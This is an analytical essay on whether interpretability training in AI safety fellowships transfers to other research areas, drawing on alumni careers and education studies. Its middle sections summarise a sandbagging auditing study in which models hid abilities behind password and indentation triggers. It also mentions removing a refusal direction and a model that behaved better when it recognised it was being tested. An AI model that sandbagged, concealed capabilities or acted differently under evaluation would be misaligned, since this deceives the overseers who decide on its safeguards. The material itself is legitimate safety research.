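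Among fellows from the MATS Summer 2024 program, 31 of the 33 who continued into the extension have published, compared with 26 of the 42 who did not. More months of funded research must help people finish papers, but MATS also chooses who gets an extension. For the spring 2024 extension, it considered mentors' endorsements and the quality of the research plan, so it probably picked people who already had promising projects. Nobody can tell from these numbers how much each factor matters.

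One way to estimate the effect of MATS would be to follow the applicants it narrowly rejected. Kidd says that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers, and that some already have experience in AI safety (Kidd). If 60% of the narrowly rejected applicants worked in the field three years later, compared with 75% of fellows of similar ability, the program's effect on retention would be closer to 15 percentage points than to 75. That comparison would not measure the effect of interpretability as a subject.

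### Changing topic without leaving the field

None of these surveys or counts separates interpretability alumni from the others, and none records both what people worked on during the fellowship and what they worked on afterwards. Retention figures don't show how many people changed areas within AI safety. If 80 of 100 interpretability fellows still work in AI safety two years later, 75 of them might still be in interpretability and 5 in evaluations or model organisms, or 30 might have stayed and 50 moved. The retention rate is 80% in both cases, but it would be reasonable to call interpretability a common route into other areas only in the second.

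The 2024 survey comes closest to showing whether alumni moved from interpretability to other research. MATS noted that interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among alumni who planned to continue in research, so many were not using it as a route into other work. One respondent was about to join an Anthropic team that works on model organisms, but the published answer doesn't include what that person had worked on at MATS. They might have been studying model organisms from the start.

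Someone could build the missing dataset without surveying alumni. A fellow's MATS stream, or the paper that came out of it, shows their first research topic, and later papers and job descriptions show what they worked on afterward. Two people could sort each later paper into interpretability, evaluations, model organisms or something else without knowing its author's stream, and a third could settle disagreements. The main gap would be unpublished work inside companies, which is serious because many alumni go there.

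Even then, the numbers would be too small to detect modest differences. With 80 interpretability alumni and 120 others, of whom 80% and 70% are still in the field, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 80 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 120) ≈ 0.061,

or about 6 points. A gap of 10 points would therefore be less than two standard errors and could easily be chance. Large differences in how often people change topic would be easier to see.

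The dataset would also need to count topic changes among fellows who started in other areas. If 40% of interpretability fellows and 40% of evaluations fellows later changed topic, the likelier explanation would be that people often change topic in their first years of research, rather than that interpretability is good general training.

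## What individual alumni went on to research

Nobody has compiled data on how often interpretability alumni change topic, but some alumni have published enough for an outsider to follow their work from one project to the next. Joseph Bloom's career is a good first example because it looks like what the training argument predicts.

Bloom studied computational biology and statistics, and Nanda mentored him in MATS's Winter 2023–24 program. According to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, he has maintained TransformerLens and written SAE Lens, a software library for working with sparse autoencoders. He now heads Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models.

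Before MATS, Bloom had already taken part in ARENA's first round and done independent research on decision transformers, which are networks that choose actions by predicting what comes next in a record of moves and rewards. *Joseph Bloom*, his progress report on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, describes how he manipulated the way one of these networks represented its goal and then turned to sparse autoencoders. His MATS project can therefore account for only part of whatever he learned about research in those years.

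### An auditing game

A model is sandbagging if it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If a model hid its ability to help with cyberattacks, its developer might release it with too few safeguards. Bloom's team worked with colleagues at Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, to find out whether testers could catch sandbagging.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a small red team against a small blue team. The red team trained five models, some of which sandbagged. The blue team had to identify which ones sandbagged and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them.

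To prove that a sandbagger really had the ability it was hiding, the red team locked it with a password. The model did badly on some tests unless its input contained the password. The rules required a gain of at least 10 percentage points with the password on at least one test, and the gain had to be statistically significant. The researchers checked this with McNemar's test, which ignores every task that came out the same both times. If the model solves b tasks only with the password and c tasks only without it, the usual form of the statistic is

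(b - c)² / (b + c),

and a value above about 3.84 counts as significant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 18 and c is 5 on 100 tasks. The statistic is 169/23 ≈ 7.3, which passes. If b is 30 and c is 17, the gap is still 13 points, but the statistic is 169/47 ≈ 3.6, which fails. A newcomer comparing two prompts on the same 20 security tasks could use the same method.

The final game had two sandbaggers. Cedar was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, that imitated a Llama model about a ninth of its size on a wide range of tests. Oak came from the same large model but underperformed only on computer security puzzles. Its full ability was unlocked when the list of tools it could use was indented with two spaces instead of the usual four.

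The other three models were honest but could easily look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a copy of the small Llama model, padded with layers that do nothing so that it seemed larger. The blue team also had the original small model as a trusted reference, but did not know that Yew was a copy of it.

To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each honest model. For the first 160 person-hours, they could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations, but not train the models. They classified only Oak correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

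The blue team then had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. They trained a model on one correct answer written by a stronger model and measured how much its score on that test rose. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team raised its estimate for Cedar from 25% to 96%. They ran out of time to try this on the security puzzles, and their estimate for Oak fell from 93% to 49%, so they finished with two of the five models correct. Later analysis found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on the puzzles by about 35 points.

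Even this method produced false alarms. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues concluded that sandbagging may be easier for developers to remove than to detect, since one demonstration brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. They also warned that real sandbaggers might be harder to unlock than password-locked models. The two games together involved only ten models and one blue team.

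### What interpretability contributed to the game

The blue team trained probes to tell honest activations from deceptive ones. To get these activations, they told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character and had it process simple statements. On Cedar, the probe scores were high across many tests. This was the best evidence anyone had in the first phase, but the blue team did not trust it enough to act on it.

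Some of their distrust was justified. Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped. Maple's scores also looked high, because the blue team had compared them with too few ordinary conversations. The false alarm disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

The blue team checked its probes by prompting each model to underperform on purpose and seeing whether the probe scores rose. Oak's scores did not rise, so the team set that probe aside, and later analysis confirmed that it could not detect Oak's sandbagging. Patching an irrelevant attention head is the same kind of check, because it also tests whether a measurement responds to what it is supposed to measure.

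Sparse autoencoders, the subject of Bloom's best-known software, were not used in the contest because training them for every model would have taken too long. After the game, the researchers tried ready-made ones on Cedar and Oak and found some suspicious latents, including one that a language model had described as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be incorrect. But on the original, honest Llama model, the most active latent during the tests was about refusing unethical requests, although the tests gave the model no reason to refuse. An auditor might have mistaken that for sandbagging too. The researchers could not agree whether autoencoders would have helped.

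The method that did best, fine-tuning on one correct answer, came from earlier research on password-locked models and requires no knowledge of activations. Bloom refereed the game, oversaw the project and co-wrote the first draft. As referee he enforced the rules, judged how clear the blue team's evidence was, and checked that the honest models showed no obvious signs of sandbagging. Refereeing needs a sceptical, careful researcher, as supporters of interpretability training would predict, but an experienced evaluator who had never studied a model's internals could probably have done it.

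### Building Oak

Jordan Taylor's case is more informative about hands-on skills. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders to rebuild a language model's activations so that the model's predictions stayed the same when the rebuilt version replaced the original. The usual aim is to rebuild activations as accurately as possible. The project required training networks as well as studying a finished one, and comparing a model's predictions before and after a change.

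For the auditing game, Taylor drafted the rules, built Oak and ran some of the follow-up experiments. The red team did not train the sandbaggers on the real test questions, so Oak had to learn to sandbag from made-up prompts that resembled security puzzles, while keeping its other abilities. This was a common difficulty because fine-tuning often does unintended damage. Baobab and Maple each lost about ten points on the security puzzles, and the red team had to leave those puzzles out for both models because nobody could be sure that the drop was accidental rather than sandbagging.

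If Taylor carried something over from his 2024 work on autoencoders, it was more likely general experience of training networks and checking whether they still work than a particular method. Cedar learned to match the smaller model's full set of next-word probabilities, which resembles what his autoencoders did, but two researchers from FAR.AI made Cedar. Taylor's own model learned only from words that the smaller model had produced. He had the general experience because his interpretability project involved training networks, and a fellow who spends ten weeks patching a model that someone else trained would not have it.

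### Nine careers

The table lists researchers who did interpretability research early in their careers and whose later work is also public. The last column classifies the later work listed, which may not be what the person does today.

| Researcher | Early interpretability work | Later work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom | Decision transformers and sparse autoencoders | Leads a team that audits models for sandbagging | Partly moved |
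| Jordan Taylor | New training method for autoencoders (2024) | Built a sandbagging model organism (2025) | Moved |
| Connor Kissane | Autoencoders for attention layers (2024) | Tried to detect sandbagging, partly with probes (2025) | Partly moved |
| Aidan Ewart | Early sparse autoencoders (2023) | Tests of whether a model has really lost knowledge that developers tried to remove (2024) | Moved |
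| Daniel Tan | Reliability of steering, or changing behaviour by adding to activations (2024) | Emergent misalignment (2025) | Moved |
| Andy Arditi | How models represent refusal (2024) | How models represent character traits (2025) | Stayed |
| Callum McDougall | What one attention head in GPT-2 Small does (2023) | Tracing computations inside one of Anthropic's models (2025) | Stayed |
| Hoagy Cunningham | Early sparse autoencoders (2023) | The same project as McDougall (2025) | Stayed |
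| Arthur Conmy | The Mary and John study (2022) | Probes for deployed models; reasoning models | Stayed |

Of the movers, Tan fits the training argument least well. He had written that interpretability taught him little about fine-tuning or evaluating language models, yet the emergent misalignment paper he then co-wrote consisted largely of that work, so he or his collaborators must have learned those skills elsewhere. He did credit interpretability with teaching him not to fool himself, and that habit fits the paper's best control, a version of the training data that involved a computer security class. His case suggests that an interpretability background did not hold him back, which is enough to support the weaker version of the claim. It does not show that he was better prepared than someone who had spent the same time fine-tuning.

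Bloom and Kissane count as partial moves because both continued to work in or near interpretability. ML Anthology's *Bloom, Joseph Isaac* lists SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, among Bloom's papers for 2025, the year the auditing paper came out. Kissane helped with the probes in the auditing game, and probing is close to what interpretability trainees practise.

Alumni who stayed in interpretability also provide evidence about transfer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that removing one direction from a chat model's activations largely stops it refusing harmful requests. Arditi's later work looked for similar directions for traits such as flattery, so his methods carried over almost unchanged, an example of near transfer.

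Conmy learned some of the skills that short interpretability projects don't teach, without leaving the field. An earlier version of MATS's *Arthur Conmy* describes him as one of the main engineers who first added probes to deployed versions of Gemini, Google's main AI model. He now works at Anthropic, and MATS still lists him as an interpretability mentor. If he moved to evaluations, an observer might attribute skills he learned at Google to his first interpretability project.

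### People who do not fit

The alumnus in MATS's 2024 survey who was about to join Anthropic's model organisms team is not in the table, because their topic at MATS is unknown. They told MATS that they were taking the job to get more experience of safety research on the most advanced models and of engineering at a company that builds them. They expected to gain this experience in the job rather than bring it from MATS.

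Marius Hobbhahn is a MATS alumnus who runs Apollo Research, an organisation known for testing whether models scheme against their users and developers. MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without the program. He does not mention his research topic in the quotation, and even if he had worked on interpretability, founding an organisation would be weak evidence that the research skills transferred. A founder needs colleagues and funders at least as much as experimental skills, and a fellowship can introduce people to both. Apollo also did interpretability research. Six of its staff are among the first names listed on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), and the blue team's probes followed a method that Apollo researchers had published.

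Other people went straight to studying sandbagging. The auditing game built on work by van der Weij and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that language models could follow instructions to selectively underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues then tested ways to bring out a model's hidden abilities and found that fine-tuning could do so. The Summer 2023 cohort had 60 fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2023*. Judging by each area's share of the projects, about 20 of them probably started in evaluations and about 12 in mechanistic interpretability.

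Some of those 20 may have done interpretability before MATS, but a newcomer did not need an interpretability fellowship to get a place in evaluations. No one has compared the later work of the 20 with that of the 12.

### Moves that may be changes of label

Interpretability researchers also now study a wider range of topics. If auditing and model organisms now count as interpretability, some people in the table may have changed the name of their work more than its content.

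In an earlier version of his profile, Bloom said that he ran the institute's White Box Evaluations Team, which was "primarily a mechanistic interpretability team" studying the risk that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. In a later version, he says that he runs Model Transparency, which works on oversight, auditing and scheming, and he does not mention interpretability. The underlying concern is much the same in both.

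But the methods did change. In the auditing game, Bloom's colleagues spent much of their effort on prompting, reading transcripts and fine-tuning. By mid-2026, Bloom's posts included one on how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The team still works on model internals. Sid Black, who built Baobab, has since posted about a tool for running probes and steering large models, which Black reports was 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives on a single GPU.

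MATS's descriptions of Nanda's work have changed in a similar way. An older MATS page, *AI Interpretability*, described his focus as reverse-engineering the algorithms that models learn. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, his fellows may now examine a model's internals or use simpler methods, such as reading and editing its chain of thought, whichever suits the problem. Conmy's stream is listed under interpretability, and his stated interests include model organisms.

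Some fellows with interpretability mentors work on evaluations or model organisms in their first project. Nanda and Conmy co-wrote the chain-of-thought study by Arcuschin and colleagues, which needed only inputs and outputs. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), with Nanda as a senior author, built improved model organisms of emergent misalignment, and in related work the same group looked for the direction in the models' activations responsible for the bad behaviour. Turner and Soligo are not in the table because they worked on both interpretability and model organisms from the start. If someone with that training later gets a job making model organisms, the job resembles the project, so their skills have not transferred very far.

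Google DeepMind's interpretability team has been the most open about the change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says its new approach is something broader than mechanistic interpretability, though it adds that the name does not matter much. One of its main examples is the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour, but only because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains how interpretability researchers helped. They computed the difference between the model's activations on prompts that described a test and on prompts that described a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The misaligned behaviour then appeared at a rate of about 8%. One could reasonably class this work as either interpretability or evaluation research.

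The team also makes the strongest claim about transfer, reporting that the "skills, tools and tastes" of mechanistic interpretability researchers transfer well to important problems outside the classic version of the field (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Nanda is more specific in his talk. He thinks these researchers can add value by working with internals, thoroughly investigating why a model behaved as it did, and knowing the many ways such investigations go wrong. The last two don't require access to internals, so they describe far transfer fairly well.

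This claim is serious because the people making it have seen it first-hand, but it is about experienced researchers, many of whom had spent years in the field. They also choose problems partly to suit their skills, so they are more likely to see those skills transfer than someone assigned a problem at random. The team also does not consider every neighbouring area equally promising. It leaves constructed model organisms off its list of good settings for open-ended exploration because findings about these artificial models may not generalise, although it regards auditing games as a useful test of whether methods work.

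One way to tell most real moves from changes of label is to ask whether a capable person who had never looked inside a model could have done most of the later work. This is largely true of Taylor's Oak, Tan's paper and Ewart's tests, so those count as moves, but it is not true of Kissane's probes. For Bloom, it is mostly true of the auditing game but not of his team's work as a whole. Three of the nine people therefore clearly moved, though that count would change if two or three of the entries had been chosen differently.

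### How success stories get chosen

The table includes nobody who left AI safety or failed, because it lists only people with a later paper or professional profile that an outsider could find, and those tend to require a good job or a notable result. Somebody who moved from interpretability to evaluations, struggled for a year and became a web developer would be much harder to find. People also often change direction without announcing it. A long-standing critic of interpretability, commenting on the DeepMind team's post, thanked Nanda for writing about the change and remarked that most people pivot quietly.

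Even a low success rate could fill a table like this. If 200 of the 631 researchers who have been through MATS did interpretability projects, and only 5% of those later moved to another area and did well there, that would still be 10 people, more than the table contains. A reader who saw only those 10 might conclude that moving usually works out, without knowing how many others had tried.

Nanda's own figures are less selective than a handful of careers, but they leave out most of the people he mentored. By the summer of 2025 he had mentored 50 junior researchers. He reported that seven of them did interpretability research at companies building the most advanced AI, and that two led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute. Introducing Nanda on the 80,000 Hours podcast that year, Rob Wiblin described the seven as doing "important work" at such companies, which could easily give the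 impression that they had spread into many areas rather than stayed in interpretability.

The other 41 may or may not have moved. The share who moved could be anywhere from 4% (2 of 50), if only the two team leaders at the institute count as having moved, to 86% (43 of 50), if everyone except the seven did. Nanda's figures were also part of an advertisement for his program, so he had reason to mention the most impressive outcomes. He acknowledged that some of his fellows, including Conmy, already had several good interpretability papers when they joined.

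The people in the table are not independent examples either. Kissane wrote his 2024 paper on autoencoders with Bloom, Conmy and Nanda, and a year later he was working on Bloom's auditing project. Ewart and Cunningham wrote their first autoencoder paper together. Personal contacts may have helped some of them join the same team, whatever skills they had learned.

Nanda's advertisement includes one detail that is less vulnerable to these problems. In the summer 2025 round, five people who took part in his training phase but did not get a place in his stream found other MATS mentors through the training phase. If those mentors worked on evaluations or control, they chose people with a few weeks of interpretability practice over other applicants, but the advertisement does not list the mentors' research areas.

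A better table would start from an old list of participants rather than from recent papers. For example, someone could look up all 30 participants in Nanda's winter 2023–24 training phase, including those who have left the field, and record what each has worked on since. The 20 who did not go on to the fellowship would be a useful comparison group, though an imperfect one because the fellows had mostly done better short projects. If the fellows later changed topic and did well more often than the people he had ranked just below them, that would be better evidence than any number of careers chosen because they had gone well.

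## Controlled studies of research training in other sciences

Bloom's and Tan's careers can't show what they would have done if their first project had been in something other than interpretability. A trial would come close to showing this. Its organisers would take applicants whom both interpretability and evaluations mentors wanted, randomly assign each to one of the two fields, and have judges who didn't know the assignments compare their later work. Nobody appears to have published such a trial, for interpretability or for any other topic in AI safety.

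Size is probably one reason. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each. For a difference of 0.3, that is

16 / 0.3² ≈ 178

people per group, or 356 in all, which is more than half of the 631 researchers who have ever taken part in MATS. Mentors would also have to give up some of their say over whom they supervise.

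Education researchers can run larger trials because schools have more pupils. The What Works Clearinghouse's *WWC Review of the Report “Learning the Control of Variables Strategy”* (2012), a US Department of Education publication, covers a trial that compared three ways of teaching one principle of experimental design to 848 fourth-graders in 39 classrooms. The closest evidence on whether research training transfers comes from schoolchildren, new doctoral students, and scientists who change fields. Some of these people differ greatly from MATS fellows, so it helps to have a way of describing how much they differ.

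### Nine kinds of distance

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether transfer is rare. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* cites Detterman's view that evidence of transfer is very hard to find, and Dyson's view that it is everywhere if one knows where to look. Barnett and Ceci thought the two sides were often comparing unlike cases. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), they proposed nine dimensions for describing a case of transfer and argued against estimating a single effect size for far transfer.

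Three of the dimensions concern what a person has learned, and the other six concern when and where the person uses it. A move from interpretability to evaluations might look like this:

| Dimension | What varies | From interpretability to evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A specific procedure or a general principle | Patching is a procedure; asking for a control is a principle |
| Performance change | Working faster, more accurately or in a different way | Mostly designing better tests |
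| Memory demands | Whether someone prompts the person to use the skill | Often nobody does |
| Knowledge domain | The subject matter | Language models in both, but cyberattacks or biology may be new |
| Physical context | The place | An office and a computer in both |
| Temporal context | The time since training | Weeks to years |
| Functional context | The purpose of the work | A research paper, then perhaps a decision about releasing a model |
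| Social context | Who else takes part | A partner and a mentor, then often a larger team |
| Modality | The form of the work | Code, graphs and written reports in both |

Moving from an interpretability project to other machine learning research keeps the place and form of the work similar, and the subject fairly similar. Time and purpose differ more, and memory demands can differ a lot. A fellow whose mentor asks every week "what was your control?" gets good at answering the question, but in the next job has to think of it unprompted. That may be why some ARENA participants wanted more guidance on baselines for evaluations two weeks after they had studied interpretability.

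### Methods and judgement

The trial with 848 pupils was about the control-of-variables strategy, which means changing one thing in an experiment and keeping everything else the same. A trainee uses this strategy when copying a single activation and leaving the rest of the run alone. *Teaching the control-of-variables strategy* (Schwichow, Croker and colleagues, 2016) combined 72 studies that compared students who had lessons in the strategy with students who had not. The 5,355 students were aged 6 to 24, and half of the studies involved children aged 12 or younger.

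They measured the effect of teaching as

g ≈ (average of taught group - average of comparison group) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for small samples. The average across studies was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.69. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who had the lessons would outscore about 73% of those who had not. This is after removing 11 of 237 comparisons with extreme results. With those included, the average was 0.77.

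Testing students on different material from the lesson shows how well the training transfers. An earlier meta-analysis by Ross, from 1988, found larger effects when students were tested on the same tasks they had practised. Schwichow and colleagues also recorded whether the content matched, but the format of the test was the only feature that made a significant difference. Across the studies, then, there is no clear sign that students did much worse on new material. But some individual experiments did find smaller effects on new material, and a non-significant difference between studies doesn't show that the difference is zero.

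Even the tests on new material required near transfer in most other respects. To be included, a test had to have students choose a fair experiment from a set, repair an unfair one or design their own, and these tasks give a strong hint about which skill to use. Schwichow and colleagues also cite follow-ups in which the effect had fallen to zero a year or more after the lessons. A fellow who runs experiments every day is less likely to forget the principle than a child who has one unit on it in science class.

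These results suggest that the general logic of a controlled experiment would carry over from interpretability to evaluations. They give much less reason to think that interpretability is a better place to learn it. Many of the lessons lasted between a few minutes and a few hours, and some of the children were six years old. An adult admitted to a selective fellowship probably knows the principle already.

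How someone teaches students to control variables seems to matter more than the topic they use. In the meta-analysis, studies that used "cognitive conflict" had an average effect of 0.80, compared with 0.53 for the others. In one cognitive-conflict study, the teacher asked which of two balls would bounce higher, dropped them from different heights, and repeated such unfair comparisons until students saw that everything except the ball had to stay the same. Having to explain why an autoencoder scores well on a random network is the same sort of lesson. Stating the rule explicitly made no significant difference (0.58 with it, 0.65 without). Nearly all the cognitive-conflict studies also had teachers demonstrate good experiments, so it's unclear which of the two helped. Still, letting a fellow be misled once by a poorly controlled experiment may teach more than giving them a checklist.

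The evidence on judgement is thinner and less encouraging. Schwichow and colleagues note that students and even adults do badly at designing or interpreting experiments when the subject matter conflicts with what they already believe. A fellow who has learned to distrust a neat description of a latent might therefore still accept an evaluation that confirms a danger they expected to find. To be as sceptical in the new area, the fellow may need to know how tests there usually go wrong.

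Research taste is even less like anything studied in this literature. Schwichow and colleagues excluded tests that mixed control of variables with other skills, such as interpreting data, so their average covers one narrow ability. It provides no evidence about whether people who learn to choose good projects in one area can do so in another.

### Short courses for new doctoral students

Many American universities run short intensive courses for students about to start a doctorate. Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Null Effects of Boot Camps and Short-Format Training for PhD Students*, followed 294 life-science students at 53 institutions and compared those who had taken such a course with those who had not. The courses lasted at most several weeks and typically covered data analysis, scientific writing and joining the academic community. They found no statistically significant difference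 between the groups on 115 measures of skill, socialisation and publishing. They noted that earlier studies had called these courses effective because participants liked them and thought them valuable.

This study compared people who did and didn't attend, without randomly assigning them. It was more demanding than a survey, since the researchers repeatedly graded the students' papers and tested them over two years, according to *When Do Workshops Work?* (Word, 2017). Word works with the Carpentries, which teaches short workshops in programming and data skills, and her article mostly criticizes the conclusions people have drawn from the result.

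Her most important point is that only 48 of the 294 students had taken a course. On any one measure, the standard error of the gap between 48 people and the other 246 is

√(1/48 + 1/246) ≈ 0.16

standard deviations, so a real benefit would have to be about 0.3 to reach two standard errors. The bar was probably higher than that. If two groups don't differ at all, 115 separate comparisons should still produce about six significant results by luck, so finding none suggests that many of the measures overlapped or that the researchers used a stricter threshold. The simplest correction, dividing the usual 5% by 115, would require a gap of about 0.55. That is nearly the whole average effect of teaching children to control variables. The study is good evidence against large benefits and weak evidence against moderate ones.

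Word also argued that the courses had different aims. If one improves writing and another helps students settle in, pooling their results can hide both effects. The students who missed out later took ordinary doctoral courses, which may have taught them the same things. Someone who doesn't get into ARENA may have no such course available, and short courses are often the only option in subjects that change quickly. *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* gives an example from biomedicine, where the number of PubMed publications referring to machine learning rose from 1,487 in 2012 to 30,684 in 2022.

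Word's positive evidence for the Carpentries is a survey in which 77% of the 530 people in the long-term follow-up said they were more confident with the tools from their workshop than before it. ARENA's before-and-after ratings are also self-reports, and the contrast between satisfied participants and Feldon's graded papers is a reason not to rely on them much. Better evidence is scarce in other fields too. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of short courses for trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons, reports benefits over periods of less than six months but uncertain lasting effects. According to *Modular, focused data science education improves biomedical learners’ abilities*, data science courses for researchers have multiplied without robust studies of whether they work.

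All of these courses are much closer to ARENA than to MATS. They also directly teach the skills their students will need, whereas the argument for interpretability projects depends on skills from one area helping in another. If a few weeks of direct teaching have no large effect two years later, we should not expect a few weeks of interpretability exercises to have a large effect in a different subject.

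### Subject knowledge and the cost of moving

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill et al., 2025) found that when established scientists move from one research community to another, their new work is less likely to get published and attracts fewer citations. The evidence particularly supported the explanation that their expertise, reputation and contacts belong to the community they left.

A fellow has had less time to build any of these, so the penalty might be smaller at the start of a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) tests for this penalty in 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at one large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the program. The researchers measured the distance between the two subjects by comparing the text of published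 abstracts in each, then compared applicants with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds.

Applicants who made an average-sized change of subject were 0.80 percentage points less likely to be admitted, compared with an overall admission rate of 15.0%. This is a relative fall of 5.3%, about the same as the effect of a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. The confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, so the penalty could be very small.

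Among the students who enrolled, those who had changed subject by the average distance graduated more slowly. At any given time before finishing, they were 10.7% less likely to graduate than comparable students who had stayed in the same subject. But the two groups published about as often as each other, and their papers were cited about as often. Xiang and colleagues found no sign that students who changed subject produced more exceptional work.

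This suggests that changing subjects early delays people more than it lowers the quality of the work they eventually produce. However, admissions committees had already filtered the students. If committees took people from other subjects only when something else in the application impressed them, those who enrolled may have been unusually able, and changing subjects would be a greater disadvantage than the result suggests.

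The penalty also seemed to be about 74% smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new subject. This reduction was not statistically significant on the researchers' main measure of distance, but it was on the two alternatives. If it is real, an interpretability fellow who wants to work on evaluations might gain as much from a co-author in that area as from another month of experiments.

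Two studies of working scientists make changing topics early in a career look more harmful. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that when a biomedical researcher's work became one standard deviation more specialised, each paper had 25.7% more impact, as measured by citations. The analysis compared researchers with themselves at other times, and the gain was largest for the least experienced. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that highly productive scientists switch topics less than others in the first 12 years of their careers and more than others later on. Low productivity may cause the early switching rather than result from it, since people who are making little progress on a topic have a good reason to leave it.

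Machine learning has been a partial exception. After 2013, as deep learning took over the field, researchers who persisted with their earlier topics produced more papers but had less impact (*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025)). This loss of impact grew gradually over the decade. Interpretability has also changed quickly, and a fellow who spent 2024 perfecting sparse autoencoders might have done better to leave them early. This is a reason to be willing to change topics, but it doesn't show that the old topic was good preparation for the new one.

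*Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023), which studied 2,094 high-energy physicists between 2000 and 2019, is the closest match for moves within a single field. Physicists with more varied knowledge and contacts changed their research areas more. A fellow can get varied knowledge and contacts from peers, and a narrowly technical interpretability project adds little to them.

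This evidence suggests that subject knowledge transfers worst. An interpretability fellow who moves to evaluations can still use what they know about how language models work. But their knowledge of the circuits literature becomes much less useful, and they have to learn what makes a cyberattack hard or how an agent's tools tend to break. The results for the doctoral students suggest that people can catch up, but that it takes them months.

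### Length, mentoring and selection

Supporters of fellowships can fairly object that a fellowship provides much more training than a summer course. MATS lasts ten or twelve weeks before any extension, and OpenAI (2026) is running its first Safety Fellowship for nearly 21 weeks, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. There is some evidence that length matters. According to *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact the Development of Professional Research Skills*, undergraduates in a two-year research program had higher ratings of research skill and more publications than those in a compressed one-year version. But the two groups were about equally likely to go on to graduate school, and students with an extra year have more time to finish papers regardless of what they learn.

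A better comparison for a mentored fellowship is the US National Institutes of Health program that brought young doctors into its laboratories for a short, intense period of research during the Vietnam War. Among 3,075 medical graduates who applied between 1965 and 1975, those who attended were twice as likely to take a research-focused job as similar applicants who passed the first screen but did not get to attend. They also published more and won more grants over their careers. The selectors may have seen promise in them that doesn't appear in the records, but the gap is large, and it supports the view that close contact with good researchers can change a career. However, comparing training with no training can't show whether the choice of topic mattered. Safety fellowships could make the same comparison with narrowly rejected applicants, whom *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship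 applicants* calls "near misses".

The objection about selection is weaker. Stricter selection makes alumni look better, but it is evidence of better training only if able people gain more from the same teaching. School studies have found mixed results on this. In the research Schwichow and colleagues reviewed, high and low achievers learned to control variables equally well in one study, low achievers gained more in two others, and another did not reproduce that advantage. Fellows may learn faster than ordinary students, but they may also have less to learn about the basics.

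Perhaps the most serious objection is that topics within AI safety are much closer together than the fields in these studies. Xiang and colleagues' measure works at the level of whole subjects, such as physics and sociology, so a move from interpretability to evaluations would probably not count as a change. Anthropic describes fellows' work on both interpretability and model organisms within one program, and some projects combine the two. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) trained model organisms in different ways and then tested how well interpretability tools worked on them.

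So researchers probably lose less by moving than the pivot studies suggest, and an interpretability fellow joining that project would have a head start on half of it. The other half involved training runs of about four hours on four high-end GPUs, which a fellow who had only downloaded finished models would have to learn to manage. The closeness of the work also helps people moving the other way. A fellow who starts by building model organisms could learn the interpretability tools about as easily, and would already know how to do the training.
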